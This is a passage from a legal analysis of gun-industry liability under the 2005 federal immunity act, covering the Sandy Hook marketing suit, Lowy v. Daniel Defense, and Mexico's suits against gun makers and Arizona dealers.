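The officers' suit also relied on negligent entrustment, but its facts show how the predicate exception works. The federal rules on who may buy a handgun, and on what the buyer must declare, expressly regulate gun sales, so the "applicable to" requirement was not a serious obstacle. The purchase form and the two men's behaviour were evidence of what the clerk knew. To show proximate cause, the officers could trace one identified pistol from the counter to the shooting, which Stephen Fox had been unable to do.

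That December the officers settled with the shop for $1 million instead of collecting the full award, according to a newspaper report that Everytown Law cites.

Other retailers have lost since then. In January 2026 a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart in a suit alleging that it had sold a gun to an employee who showed obvious signs of mental illness and intoxication. Six months later, a seller of pistol-building kits was ordered to pay more than $100 million over the death of a Kentucky teenager, the Associated Press reported in *Ghost gun company ordered to pay $100M* (2026). But the company had defaulted, so the award is weak evidence of how such a claim would fare against a defendant that contested it.

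All three defendants sold directly to the public. A manufacturer is seldom present when a customer lies on a form, so a plaintiff suing a manufacturer must usually find a different violation or show that the company helped the dealer commit this one.

### Guns, parts and accessories

Plaintiffs do not need an exception if the product they are suing over is not a "qualified product". In October 2026 a judge ruled that the act does not cover magazines, the containers that feed cartridges into a gun (Knighton, 2026, *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA*). At least two trial courts had already ruled the same way on large-capacity magazines.

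In August 2019 a gunman outside a bar in Dayton, Ohio, fired 41 rounds in less than 30 seconds and killed nine people. He used a 100-round drum magazine, according to *Green v. Kyung Chang Industry USA, Inc*, a page by Brady, the gun-control organisation whose lawyers represent the victims' families. The families sued the magazine's maker in Nevada. The judge let the suit proceed because the magazine was an accessory rather than a component part, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Gun Magazine Maker Can Be Liable in Ohio Mass Shooting Lawsuit* (2022).

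The other court was in Louisville. In April 2023 a man bought a rifle from River City Firearms, along with three large-capacity magazines, a sight and a grip. Six days later he killed five people at a bank. The plaintiffs planned their complaint around the 2005 act. For the rifle, they sued only the shop and relied on the act's exceptions. They limited their ordinary negligence claims to the add-ons, and brought those claims against the shop, the distributor and the magazine maker, Magpul.

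Judge Mitch Perry's test was whether an item is essential for the gun to work or merely makes it more effective or better looking. He easily classed the sight and the grip as accessories. He called the magazines a closer question but decided they were accessories too, because the shop sold them separately and the rifle could fire a shot without one.

This reading of "component part" is defensible, but it doesn't fit well with how people use the weapon. Without a magazine, the shooter would have had to load each round by hand. Perry also accepted that a bump stock, a device for firing faster, becomes a component when it replaces the rifle's ordinary stock. The same reasoning could apply to a large magazine that replaces a small one. Trial court rulings do not bind other courts, so a judge elsewhere may well disagree.

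Magpul (2026) asked the court to reconsider. It compared itself to the distiller Jim Beam, which nobody would hold liable just because a shop sold its bourbon to a man who later drove drunk. It also complained that immunity is worth little if granted late. The company had already collected more than a terabyte of data and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on discovery, and the plaintiffs had not yet scheduled any depositions. Kentucky's legislature had meanwhile passed a law on how the state's courts should interpret disputed definitions in the federal act, but Magpul said the law applies only to suits filed after it took effect.

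The bourbon comparison leaves out the plaintiffs' main allegation. They say River City had a long history of trouble with federal regulators, that police had recovered a disproportionate number of its guns at crime scenes, and that Magpul and the distributor kept supplying it and rewarded shops for selling add-ons. That is a negligent distribution claim much like the one New York's highest court rejected in *Hamilton*, except that it concerns one named shop. Perry took the allegations as true and allowed the claim to proceed under ordinary Kentucky negligence law. He held that the gunman's crime did not break the chain of causation, because such a crime was the risk that made the defendants' alleged conduct careless.

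## The Sandy Hook suit: liability for how a rifle was marketed

The families who sued over the Sandy Hook school massacre couldn't use the Louisville plaintiffs' tactic of suing over add-ons, because they objected to the rifle itself. They had to fit their suit into one of the act's exceptions. They tried negligent entrustment, which failed, and the predicate exception, which the Connecticut Supreme Court allowed in 2019 only for their complaint about advertising.

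### The rifle and its advertising

On December 14, 2012, twenty-year-old Adam Lanza shot his way into Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. He fired at least 154 rounds in under four and a half minutes, killing twenty first-graders and six staff members, and then killed himself. He used a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, Remington's version of the AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle that closely resembles the army's M16.

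Remington sold the rifle to a distributor, which sold it to a shop in East Windsor. Lanza's mother, Nancy, bought it there in March 2010, when he was seventeen and wanted to join the Army Rangers. According to the families, she meant to give him the rifle or share it with him as a way to connect.

The estates of nine of those killed sued Remington, the distributor and the shop in December 2014. The companies tried to have the claims thrown out before trial, so the judges had to assume that the families' allegations were true. Palmer (2019) set out those allegations in the majority opinion in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*.

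The companies' advertisements and catalogues showed soldiers patrolling jungles with Bushmaster rifles. The companies called civilian rifles "the ultimate combat weapons system" and claimed that Navy SEALs, Green Berets and Rangers had used the AR-15. One advertisement showed a close-up of the rifle with the slogan "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." The families said this was nothing like the way the companies promoted rifles for hunting and target shooting.

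In their briefs, the families also accused the companies of marketing the rifle to unstable teenage boys and licensing it for use in violent video games. The court did not consider these accusations because the families had not clearly made them in the complaint.

### Why negligent entrustment failed

The court traced negligent entrustment to an 1816 English case in which a man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun and she accidentally shot another child. He was liable because he knew she was too young for the errand. Connecticut's courts still look at what the supplier knew, or had reason to know, about the person it directly supplied.

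None of the three sales met this test. Remington had no reason to think its distributor would misuse the rifle, and the distributor had no reason to think the shop would. The families accepted that the shop's staff had not been careless in selling to Nancy Lanza.

The plaintiffs asked the court for a wider rule, under which a company would be liable if it could foresee that the gun would eventually reach someone dangerous. They said that Remington marketed its rifles to young men who played shooting games, and that people who buy such rifles often share them with their families.

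Some courts elsewhere had stretched the doctrine slightly, allowing claims where a parent bought a gun for a child who was standing at the counter. A supplier can also be liable if the recipient belongs to a plainly unfit group, as when someone gives a small child a car to drive. But nobody at the shop knew that Nancy Lanza had a son who might use the rifle, and most young men can handle one without shooting anybody. The families relied on the fact that a few buyers share their rifles with their sons and far fewer sons commit massacres. Palmer thought this reasoning would make every sale of such a rifle to a civilian negligent. Like the plaintiffs in *Hamilton*, the families had evidence about a whole market but none about a particular buyer.

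### Why the advertising claim survived

The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in any trade. The state's courts judge unfairness by a test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, devised in the 1960s for cigarette advertising. The test covers conduct that is "immoral, unethical, oppressive and unscrupulous".

The families argued that selling the rifle to civilians was unfair in itself, and also that the companies had promoted it unfairly. The sales claim failed because it had a three-year time limit and the last sale, in March 2010, was more than four years before the suit. The advertising claim survived because the families had described the advertising in the present tense, which suggested that it had continued. The court added in a footnote that federal immunity or Connecticut's product-liability law would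 have barred the sales claim even if the families had brought it in time. The distinction between selling a product and promoting particular uses of it would matter to the maker of any lawful product, including AI accelerators.

The companies also argued that only their customers, competitors or business partners could sue under the trade practices act. The trial judge had agreed, but the high court did not. A false advertisement mainly harms the customer who believes it, whereas one that encourages dangerous behaviour may harm anyone nearby. In Palmer's example, a driver copies a stunt from a commercial for a car he doesn't own and hits a pedestrian. In 2001 the same court had rejected a suit by the city of Bridgeport over the public costs of gun violence because those costs were too indirect, but the Sandy Hook victims had themselves been shot.

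The federal act was the harder obstacle. The predicate statute must be "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and Connecticut's law does not mention guns. The majority's best argument was that by including the word "marketing", Congress presumably meant the exception to cover general laws on unfair trade. When Congress passed the act in 2005, no federal statute dealt specifically with gun advertising, only a handful of states had such a law, and regulators mostly used general unfair-trade laws against bad advertising. In 1999, for instance, the FTC had stopped the brewer Beck's from showing young people drinking on a sailing boat. A Connecticut court had also applied the state's law to a gun dealer in 1991, which helped satisfy the test from *City of New York v. Beretta*.

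Three of the seven judges dissented on this point. Chief Justice Richard Robinson conceded that "applicable" could have the broad meaning. But both examples that Congress wrote into the exception concern the gun trade specifically, so he thought the exception should cover only statutes that do the same. He would have thrown out the whole suit. The industry's trade association, NSSF (2019), called his dissent "well-reasoned".

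The majority had the better reading of "marketing", though not by as much as it suggested. It listed gun-advertising rules in California, New Jersey and Rhode Island, so even on Robinson's view the word would have had some meaning, though not much. His concern that a law covering almost every business could undo the immunity is serious. The majority answered it by letting the families go to trial only on the allegation that these companies had promoted this rifle for criminal attacks. Day Pitney's *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), a law firm's commentary, still called the result a "stunning victory" for the families.

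### What the families would have had to prove

The most obvious weakness in the case was that Nancy Lanza had bought the rifle. The families based their theory on her son's choice of weapon on the morning of the attack, and did not try to show that an advertisement had persuaded her. He had access to at least three handguns, a shotgun, two bolt-action rifles and three samurai swords, and he took the Bushmaster. They alleged that he chose it partly because the marketing associated it with the army, and that with another weapon he would have killed fewer people, if he had attacked the school at all.

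This theory avoids the problem that Lanza's mother bought the rifle, but it would have been very hard to prove. The families would have needed to show that Lanza had come across the marketing, that it affected his choice, and that some victims would have lived if he had used a different weapon. Their own complaint alleged that he also chose the rifle because it was efficient at killing. If that was reason enough, he would have chosen it regardless of the advertising. Lanza was dead and could not explain his choice. Palmer acknowledged that proving the link might be "a Herculean task".

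Such a claim failed in an earlier California case, *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001). Victims of a mass shooting sued a company that had advertised its assault pistols as having "excellent resistance to finger prints", which is close to an appeal to criminals. The California Supreme Court still ruled for the company, partly because there was no evidence that the gunman had ever seen its advertising. The Connecticut judges did not question that reasoning; they were deciding only whether the families should have a chance to produce the evidence.

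The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal in November 2019, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2020. In February 2022 the nine families settled for $73 million, which Remington's insurers paid. Remington admitted no liability, and the agreement provided for the release of internal company documents. No judge or jury decided whether the advertising had broken Connecticut law or caused any of the deaths.

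The settlement is therefore good evidence that a marketing claim can be expensive for a gun maker once it gets past the immunity, but it does little to show that the claim was right. Insurers might well pay a large sum to keep a jury from hearing about the murder of twenty small children, even if they thought the proof of causation was weak. The settlement compares uncomfortably with *Hamilton*, where Stephen Fox persuaded a jury on causation but ended up with nothing.

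### Lowy v. Daniel Defense

The same theory is now before the federal courts, in a case where the gunman bought the weapons himself. On April 22, 2022, Raymond Spencer, a 23-year-old from Virginia, fired about 239 shots from an apartment overlooking the Edmund Burke School in Washington, D.C. He shot Karen Lowy as she waited in her car to collect her daughter, and doctors had to resuscitate her twice. He also shot Antonio Harris, a security guard, in the abdomen as Harris shouted at students to get back inside. Harris lost a kidney and much of his liver. Spencer streamed the attack online and then killed himself.

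Lowy, her daughter and Harris sued more than a dozen companies in federal court in Virginia in late 2023. The companies had made rifles, accessories or ammunition that Spencer owned. The main claims rest on Virginia's laws against false advertising and unfair consumer practices, but the plaintiffs also accuse some of the companies of negligence and of breaking machine-gun laws. They say the companies designed their advertising to appeal to impulsive young men who fantasise about combat, while knowing that such men commit mass shootings.

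Spencer made his own purchases, which avoids a difficulty in the Sandy Hook case, where the killer's mother, Nancy Lanza, had bought the rifle. But the Sandy Hook families were suing over one rifle that the killer had certainly used. The Washington plaintiffs sued the makers of many products, and they do not claim that Spencer fired or used every one of them in the attack.

In July 2024 Judge Claude Hilton dismissed the case on two grounds. He ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to sue in federal court. Standing requires, among other things, an injury "fairly traceable" to what the defendant did. Because Spencer, rather than the companies, had directly injured the victims, Hilton required the plaintiffs to allege that the advertising had a "determinative or coercive effect" on Spencer, and found that they had not. He also held that the PLCAA barred all their claims.

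The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, revived the case 2–1 on February 11, 2026. King (2026) held in *Lowy v. Daniel Defense, LLC* that an injury is also traceable to a defendant whose conduct had a "predictable effect" on the person who inflicted it. The majority concluded that the plaintiffs' allegations met both that standard and Hilton's stricter one.

The majority did not decide whether the PLCAA bars the suit. It reasoned that Hilton had no power to rule on the immunity once he found that he lacked jurisdiction, so it set aside that part of his decision and sent the case back. The companies can raise the immunity again, and a Virginia judge may have to decide the question that divided the Connecticut court. The majority also did not find that the advertising was a proximate cause of the shooting. King noted that plaintiffs need to show less to establish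 standing than to win a tort suit. The decision is therefore much narrower than the one in Connecticut, where the court held that an advertising claim fits the predicate exception.

### Must the shooter have seen the advertisements?

The plaintiffs reproduced dozens of advertisements and social-media posts in their complaints but did not identify one that Spencer had seen. They alleged that the companies' marketing had reached and influenced him while he researched and planned the attack. They made this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they plead something they expect to prove later.

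In July 2026 the gun makers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. Their lawyers, Murphy, Rowen and Garcia (2026), argued in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the claim fails because speech cannot affect someone who never saw or heard it. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Spencer had an account on the social networks where the posts appeared. Tens of thousands of people saw some of the posts, and the plaintiffs do not claim that any of them turned violent as a result.

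Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who dissented in the Fourth Circuit, had made much the same complaint about the missing link. He added that if the marketing influenced Spencer while he was planning the shooting, Spencer had already decided to commit it. He also rejected the idea that the plaintiffs had no way of learning more, saying they could have hired investigators, or sued Spencer's estate and used that suit to demand information from the companies.

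The majority rejected the idea that, this early in the case, the plaintiffs had to allege that Spencer saw each advertisement, because the companies and the police held the relevant records. The companies run their own social-media accounts and mailing lists, so they may be able to find out whether he followed them. The majority also thought the allegations made his exposure plausible. Spencer called himself "an AR-15 aficionado", bought gun products from online retailers and apparently looked for instructional videos. He then carried out an attack that resembled the sniper imagery in some of the advertisements.

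Some of this disagreement is about when plaintiffs must prove that the marketing reached the shooter. A plaintiff who cannot show this at trial will probably lose, as the plaintiffs in *Merrill* did. But it seems harsh to require victims to name each advertisement before they have seen the gunman's phone or computer. Lanza's victims did not have to identify a particular advertisement at that stage.

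The timing problem is less damaging than Quattlebaum suggested. Marketing that reached Spencer after he had decided to attack could still have affected which weapons he bought and how many, which is roughly what the Sandy Hook families alleged about Lanza. The argument about the thousands of peaceful viewers is stronger because it makes Spencer's reaction hard to call predictable, although it does not prove that the posts had no effect on him.

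The majority's approach is weakest when applied to each company separately. Owning a company's ammunition magazine is not much evidence of having seen its advertising, since Spencer could have bought it in a shop. The plaintiffs have since proposed an amended complaint alleging that he bought products directly from two of the companies, FosTech and Torkmag, which would at least put him in contact with those two. If courts required such a fact about every defendant, plaintiffs could still sue without the gunman's browsing history, but they could no longer sue every company whose products he owned.

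Murphy and colleagues also told the Supreme Court that the federal appeals courts are split three to three over the test for standing when a third party inflicts the injury. They said the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits require a determinative or coercive effect on the third party, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth accept a predictable one. They placed the case alongside recent rulings in which courts declined to hold companies responsible for their customers' crimes, including the 2025 decision on Mexico's suit, in which the justices gave little weight to complaints about gun advertising.

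The plaintiffs at first waived their right to respond to the petition, which the justices were due to consider on September 28. In August the Court asked for a response, according to the docket in *Daniel Defense, LLC v. Lowy* (U.S. Supreme Court, No. 26-60, 2026). That suggests at least one justice wanted a closer look. The plaintiffs filed their opposition on October 26, and the gun makers replied on November 10. The Court then scheduled the petition for its private conference on December 4, 2026. West Virginia and 21 other states have filed a brief, as has the National Rifle Association.

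The gun makers want the Supreme Court to reverse the Fourth Circuit, if necessary without hearing argument. A ruling that the plaintiffs lack standing would make such suits much harder to bring in federal court. But state courts set their own rules on who may sue, and the Sandy Hook families sued in state court.

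## Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and the 2025 Supreme Court ruling

The gun makers in *Lowy* cited a 2025 ruling in a suit that the government of Mexico brought over guns that traffickers had carried across the border to drug cartels. The suit was the first case about gun companies' liability that the Supreme Court had considered, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*. The court ruled unanimously for the makers, holding that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided and abetted illegal gun sales. It left several other questions undecided.

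### What Mexico alleged

Mexico sued Smith & Wesson and six other gun makers in August 2021 in federal court in Massachusetts, where Smith & Wesson had its headquarters. The others were Beretta, Century Arms, Colt, Glock, Ruger and Barrett. Barrett makes a .50 calibre sniper rifle that can shoot down a helicopter, and Mexico said the rest made the guns found most often at its crime scenes. Mexico also sued Interstate Arms, a Boston-area wholesaler that resold most of these companies' guns to dealers across the United States.

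Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year. In its complaint (reprinted in Smith & Wesson, 2024), Mexico alleged that 70 to 90% of the guns found at its crime scenes came from the United States. It estimated that traffickers bring in more than half a million American guns a year and that the defendants made over 68% of them, or about 340,000.

Estimates of how many guns are smuggled into Mexico are rough, because nobody can count them directly. Just Security cites a Mexican government estimate of 200,000 a year and a later one by American agencies of between 250,000 and 1 million. The American share of the guns Mexico seizes is better documented. In early 2026 Mexico's defence secretary put it at 80% of more than 23,000 firearms, according to *Arizona gun shop owner is first to face terrorism related charges* (2026), a report by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists.

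Mexico mainly alleged that the gun makers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. It said that fewer than 10% of dealers sold about 90% of crime guns, that the Washington Post had named the twelve dealers whose guns Mexican authorities recovered most often in 2010, and that the makers kept supplying them. Mexico also described the conduct of a few shops, including X-Caliber Guns in Phoenix. It said that in 2007 and 2008 X-Caliber sold more than 650 guns to straw purchasers whom a cartel had recruited, and advised one of them to split up the purchases to avoid suspicion.

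Mexico also objected that the makers put no safety conditions on their distributors and dealers. They could have banned bulk sales to one customer and sales at gun shows or from dealers' homes, and monitored how dealers sold their guns. Mexico pointed out that Weinstein had recommended similar reforms in the NAACP case and that Smith & Wesson had promised some of them in 2000. Mexico argued that makers could not treat a dealer's federal licence as proof of good behaviour, because the federal firearms bureau inspected only about 11,000 of 135,000 licensees a year.

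The remaining allegations were about design and marketing. Mexico said the makers produced military-style rifles with the criminal market in mind, and guns whose serial numbers criminals could file off. Colt sold pistols called "El Jefe" and "El Grito", and another with a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

### From negligence to aiding and abetting

Most of this amounts to a negligence claim much like the one in *Hamilton*. Mexico relied on the predicate exception to get past the PLCAA, so it had to allege that the makers knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns.

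Federal law punishes anyone who aids and abets a federal crime as if they had committed it. Although the makers had not sold guns to traffickers themselves, a maker that had aided a dealer's illegal sale would have broken a gun law too, and Mexico could then pursue its negligence claims.

The trial court dismissed the suit in 2022. Mexico had argued that the PLCAA does not cover injuries in another country. In *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. Smith & Wesson Brands Inc* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, rejected that argument because the companies had sold the guns in the United States. But it revived the suit because Mexico had plausibly alleged that the companies' aiding and abetting proximately caused its injuries.

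The appeals judges imagined a gun maker, a distributor and a dealer standing side by side at the border. The maker passes ten guns down the line, and the dealer hands them to ten customers, eight of whom are well-known cartel agents. The maker then adjusts its advertising to appeal more to the cartel and supplies more guns, over and over. The judges thought such a maker would plainly be aiding illegal sales, and that Mexico's allegations were "fairly analogous".

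Back in the trial court, the judge dismissed the claims against every maker except Smith & Wesson because the court lacked personal jurisdiction over the others, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant, which depends on the defendant's connection with the place where the court sits. Mexico News Daily's *US judge dismisses majority of Mexico's claims in suit against gun manufacturers* reports that Lawrence Keane, the gun industry's chief lawyer at the NSSF, accused Mexico of "obvious forum-shopping". The Supreme Court agreed in October 2024 to hear the case, and it later discussed the allegations against all seven makers.

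### What counts as aiding and abetting

Justice Elena Kagan wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, issued on June 5, 2025. She started from Judge Learned Hand's definition, under which an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and try to make it succeed. She then drew three principles from the Court's earlier cases.

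An accomplice is usually liable for helping with specific wrongful acts. A plaintiff who alleges that a company aided a whole category of crimes must show that the company's participation was correspondingly "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

Aiding a crime also normally requires doing something wrong (misfeasance) rather than failing to do something (nonfeasance). Even a blameworthy failure to stop a crime will rarely make a company an accomplice unless the company has an independent duty to act.

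Finally, ordinary business that sometimes happens to help a criminal is unlikely to make a merchant an accomplice. A merchant who knows that some customers will misuse the goods is an accomplice only if the merchant also does something to promote the crime, beyond offering the goods on the open market.

Kagan illustrated these principles with two cases. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that had supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, more than 300 times as much morphine by weight. It offered him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the federal narcotics bureau had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking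 doctors were buying from it.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack had sued several social-media companies, alleging that they knew ISIS supporters were recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had not done enough to remove them. The Court ordered the suit dismissed because the companies had not encouraged ISIS or given it special treatment, and had dealt with its supporters in the same distant way as with their billion-plus other users. Knowing that some "bad actors" were taking advantage of the service was not enough to make the companies liable, even if they could have done more to stop them.

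### Why Mexico's allegations failed

Before trial, a plaintiff must allege facts that make the claim plausible. Justice Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally to Mexican traffickers and that the makers knew it, but this knowledge did not show that the makers wanted those sales to happen.

Mexico accused all the makers of helping an unspecified number of rogue dealers. It did not allege that a particular maker had helped a particular dealer sell guns to a particular trafficker, so it had to meet the higher standard for systemic assistance.

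Kagan doubted that selling guns to known rogue dealers could ever count as aiding and abetting by itself. Mexico relied on *Direct Sales*, in which a pharmacy had pushed one customer to buy suspiciously large amounts, but Mexico itself alleged that the gun makers sold to everyone on equivalent terms.

In any case, she did not think Mexico had plausibly alleged that the makers knew who the rogue dealers were. The makers sold to distributors, whose independence Mexico had never disputed, and the distributors sold to the dealers. Mexico therefore had to give some reason to believe that makers paid attention to individual dealers "two levels down", and it had not. It had sued one distributor but said almost nothing about how that company chose its dealers.

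Kagan also noted that Mexico itself had said government agencies only sporadically told companies which dealers had sold the guns traced from Mexico. The Washington Post list did not help much, because a shop could have appeared on it by being large or close to the border.

Kagan dealt more briefly with the other allegations. She wrote that a responsible maker might well restrict bulk sales or monitor its dealers, but that failing to do so was "passive nonfeasance", particularly in an industry that is already highly regulated. Military-style rifles are widely legal, and the AR-15 is the most popular rifle in the country. Pistols with Spanish names might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels. Federal law does not require serial numbers to be impossible to remove. Kagan concluded that if the predicate exception covered Mexico's suit, it would eliminate most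 of the immunity that Congress had created.

Kagan was a little unfair in writing that Mexico had not named the rogue dealers, apart from citing the newspaper list. The complaint named X-Caliber and several other shops and described what they had sold. But those sales were years old and, more importantly, Mexico had not shown that a particular maker learned about a particular shop and deliberately helped it keep selling illegally.

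### Is selling a gun an omission?

The distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance works well for Mexico's complaint about missing controls, but less well for its complaint about rogue dealers. Mexico wanted the makers to stop shipping guns that would reach those dealers, and shipping guns is an act rather than a failure to police strangers.

Kagan's better answer to that allegation was that the shipments were routine. If a company supplies a criminal on the same terms as everyone else, the sale alone is weak evidence that it wants the crime to succeed. That seems right for a maker that does not know which of its dealers are criminals, but it is less convincing for one that knows and chooses to supply them on the same terms anyway.

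The First Circuit's border hypothetical avoided this difficulty by assuming the missing facts, with a gun maker that can see the cartel agents and adjusts its advertising to suit them. Mexico's actual allegations involved companies that might never have heard of the dealer, let alone the customer. The First Circuit and the Supreme Court disagreed somewhat about the law, but more about how much knowledge a judge could infer from widespread reports of trafficking.

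An uncomfortable consequence is that a maker faces less legal risk if it does not investigate its dealers. Mexico alleged that the makers could have required dealers to forward trace requests but had remained wilfully blind. It quoted Weinstein's finding that companies avoided acting because it might look like admitting they were partly responsible. Kagan accepted that the makers could have done more to identify the rogue dealers, but treated this failure as indifference rather than assistance.

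### The two concurrences

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but raised another possible obstacle for plaintiffs. The predicate exception requires a company to have "violated" a statute. Thomas suggested this might mean a court or other tribunal must already have found the company guilty or liable. Otherwise, he wrote, a company might have to defend itself against a criminal accusation in a civil trial, without the usual protections for criminal defendants. A plaintiff might even rely on an alleged violation after the company had been cleared of it.

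Thomas did not reach a firm conclusion, and no other justice joined his opinion. If courts adopted his reading, victims would often depend on prosecutors to act first. ICIJ reported that American gun dealers had rarely faced consequences for their part in moving guns to Mexico, which means many suits would probably fail at the outset.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the main flaw in Mexico's suit was that it did not tie its claims to violations of particular statutes. Mexico had instead criticised industry-wide practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". In her view, Congress passed the PLCAA so that elected representatives, rather than judges, would decide what gun companies must do. The predicate exception fits that purpose because it lets victims enforce duties that a legislature has already imposed.

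Jackson's reasoning leaves room for future suits, because a state legislature can create the duties that Mexico's case lacked. She also said her conclusion did not depend on whether the same business practices might amount to aiding and abetting in another legal setting.

### What the Court did not decide

The justices did not decide whether the makers had been negligent. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy that agreed with the ruling, attributes this to the PLCAA, under which proof of negligence would not have been enough for Mexico to win. Kagan described what Mexico had plausibly alleged as "a lesser wrong". A plaintiff suing a company outside the gun industry would not face the PLCAA's immunity and could argue negligence directly.

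The Supreme Court also did not decide whether the makers' conduct had proximately caused Mexico's injuries. The First Circuit had found that Mexico plausibly alleged this, but the Supreme Court did not need to consider the question once it had rejected the aiding-and-abetting claim.

Proximate cause would have been a serious problem for Mexico. A gun normally passed from the maker through a distributor, a dealer, a straw purchaser and a smuggler before reaching a cartel, and Mexico was claiming for the resulting costs to the country as well as for injuries to its police and soldiers. Its evidence included a fall in its homicide rate between 1999 and 2004 and a sharp rise after an American ban on assault weapons expired. The timing is suggestive, but national homicide figures cannot show which company's guns or practices were responsible.

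### Victory for whom?

The gun industry welcomed the ruling. Keane called it "a tremendous victory for the firearm industry and the rule of law", Fortune (2025) reported. The National Rifle Association called it a "HUGE LEGAL WIN", according to Bloomberg Law's *Gunmakers Shielded From Mexico Lawsuit, Supreme Court Rules*.

Others cared more about the protection for ordinary sellers. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2025), the group's lawyer Cory Andrews said that an accomplice must do more than routinely sell a legal product that criminals occasionally use. This matters well beyond guns because Kagan drew on general accomplice law and a case about social media. Celis (2025), of Maastricht University, called the opinion a "brilliant judgment".

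Some commentators read the decision more narrowly. A Just Security article, whose contributor had signed a brief supporting Mexico, stressed that the justices had not given gun companies blanket immunity. It said that a maker that actively helped traffickers could still be liable and that the opinion gave future plaintiffs "a clearer roadmap", but it criticized the Court for requiring so much detail so early in a case. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, which welcomed the ruling, also concluded that it "leaves many doors open".

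The narrow reading is legally correct, since the Court ruled only on what Mexico had alleged about aiding and abetting. But the industry still had good reason to celebrate, because plaintiffs who know what they need to allege may lose before they get access to the companies' files.

### What a stronger complaint would need

Kagan did not write a checklist, but her objections suggest which facts would have helped Mexico:

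- Specific illegal sales, with the dealer, the buyer, the date and the law that the dealer broke.
- Evidence that the maker knew about that dealer. This could be a warning from the authorities, information from a distributor, or records showing that the maker tracked individual dealers.
- Evidence that the distributor was not really independent, if the maker used it to supply a dealer it knew was breaking the law.
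- Special treatment of the dealer, such as discounts, sales pressure, or orders too large for its lawful business to explain.
- A decision to keep encouraging those orders after a warning.
- A separate legal duty to act, if the plaintiff is complaining about something the maker failed to do.
- A design or advertising campaign that demand from lawful customers cannot easily explain.

A plaintiff would not need all of these. The pharmacy in *Direct Sales* dealt with Tate directly, without a distributor, and its discounts and sales pressure made its intentions fairly clear. A suit against an entire industry would need similar evidence about many transactions, so future plaintiffs will probably prefer to sue over one company's dealings with one shop.

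### Mexico's suit against Arizona dealers

Mexico already had such a case, filed in 2022, against five Arizona gun dealers. They are Diamondback Shooting Sports, SnG Tactical and the Hub in Tucson, Ammo A-Z in Phoenix, and Sprague's Sports in Yuma. Mexico said when it filed that they were among the Arizona dealers whose guns its authorities recovered most often.

In this case Mexico could describe individual sales. It alleged that SnG Tactical sold Isaias Delgado more than $80,000 worth of guns, including eleven in two weeks, and that he paid for many in cash. KAWC (2025), a public radio station in Yuma, reported that in 2019 Diamondback sold thousands of rounds of ammunition to two people who tried to cross into Mexico the same day. Customs officers found the ammunition, and prosecutors charged the pair with trafficking.

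Judge Rosemary Márquez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona let the main claims proceed in *Mexico v. Diamondback Shooting Sports* (2024). She held that the predicate exception applied because Mexico had alleged that the dealers knowingly broke federal laws on straw purchases, sales records and trafficking. These laws, like those in the Badger Guns case, are specifically about guns.

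Márquez also found a duty of care, which the judges in *Hamilton* had refused to find. The dealers argued that they had no special relationship with Mexico or the cartels. Márquez answered that in Arizona a duty can also come from a statute that protects a group of people against a particular kind of harm. She read the federal gun laws as protecting victims of gun violence. An Arizona appeals court had earlier found that Glock and the operators of a gun show owed no such duty, but nobody in that case had alleged an illegal sale.

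The judge rejected the argument that the cartels' crimes broke the chain of causation, because violence in Mexico is a foreseeable result of selling military-style rifles to people who show clear signs of being traffickers. As in Connecticut, this was a ruling on allegations, so Mexico still has to prove what the dealers knew and what harm their sales caused.

Márquez dismissed several other claims. She treated Mexico as a private plaintiff, so the public-nuisance claim failed for the reason that had defeated the NAACP. The consumer-fraud claim failed partly because Arizona's law, unlike Connecticut's, requires someone to have relied on a misleading statement. She also dismissed the federal racketeering claims. Mexico kept its claims for negligence, negligent entrustment, gross negligence and unjust enrichment, according to a summary by Zagaris (2024).

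The Supreme Court's ruling helps these dealers less than it helped the makers. Mexico accuses the dealers of making illegal sales themselves, often face to face with the buyer, so it need not show that they knew about a shop two levels down the supply chain. But Márquez relied partly on the First Circuit's discussion of proximate cause, and the Supreme Court reversed that court's judgment without saying whether the discussion was right. The dealers can therefore still contest proximate cause.

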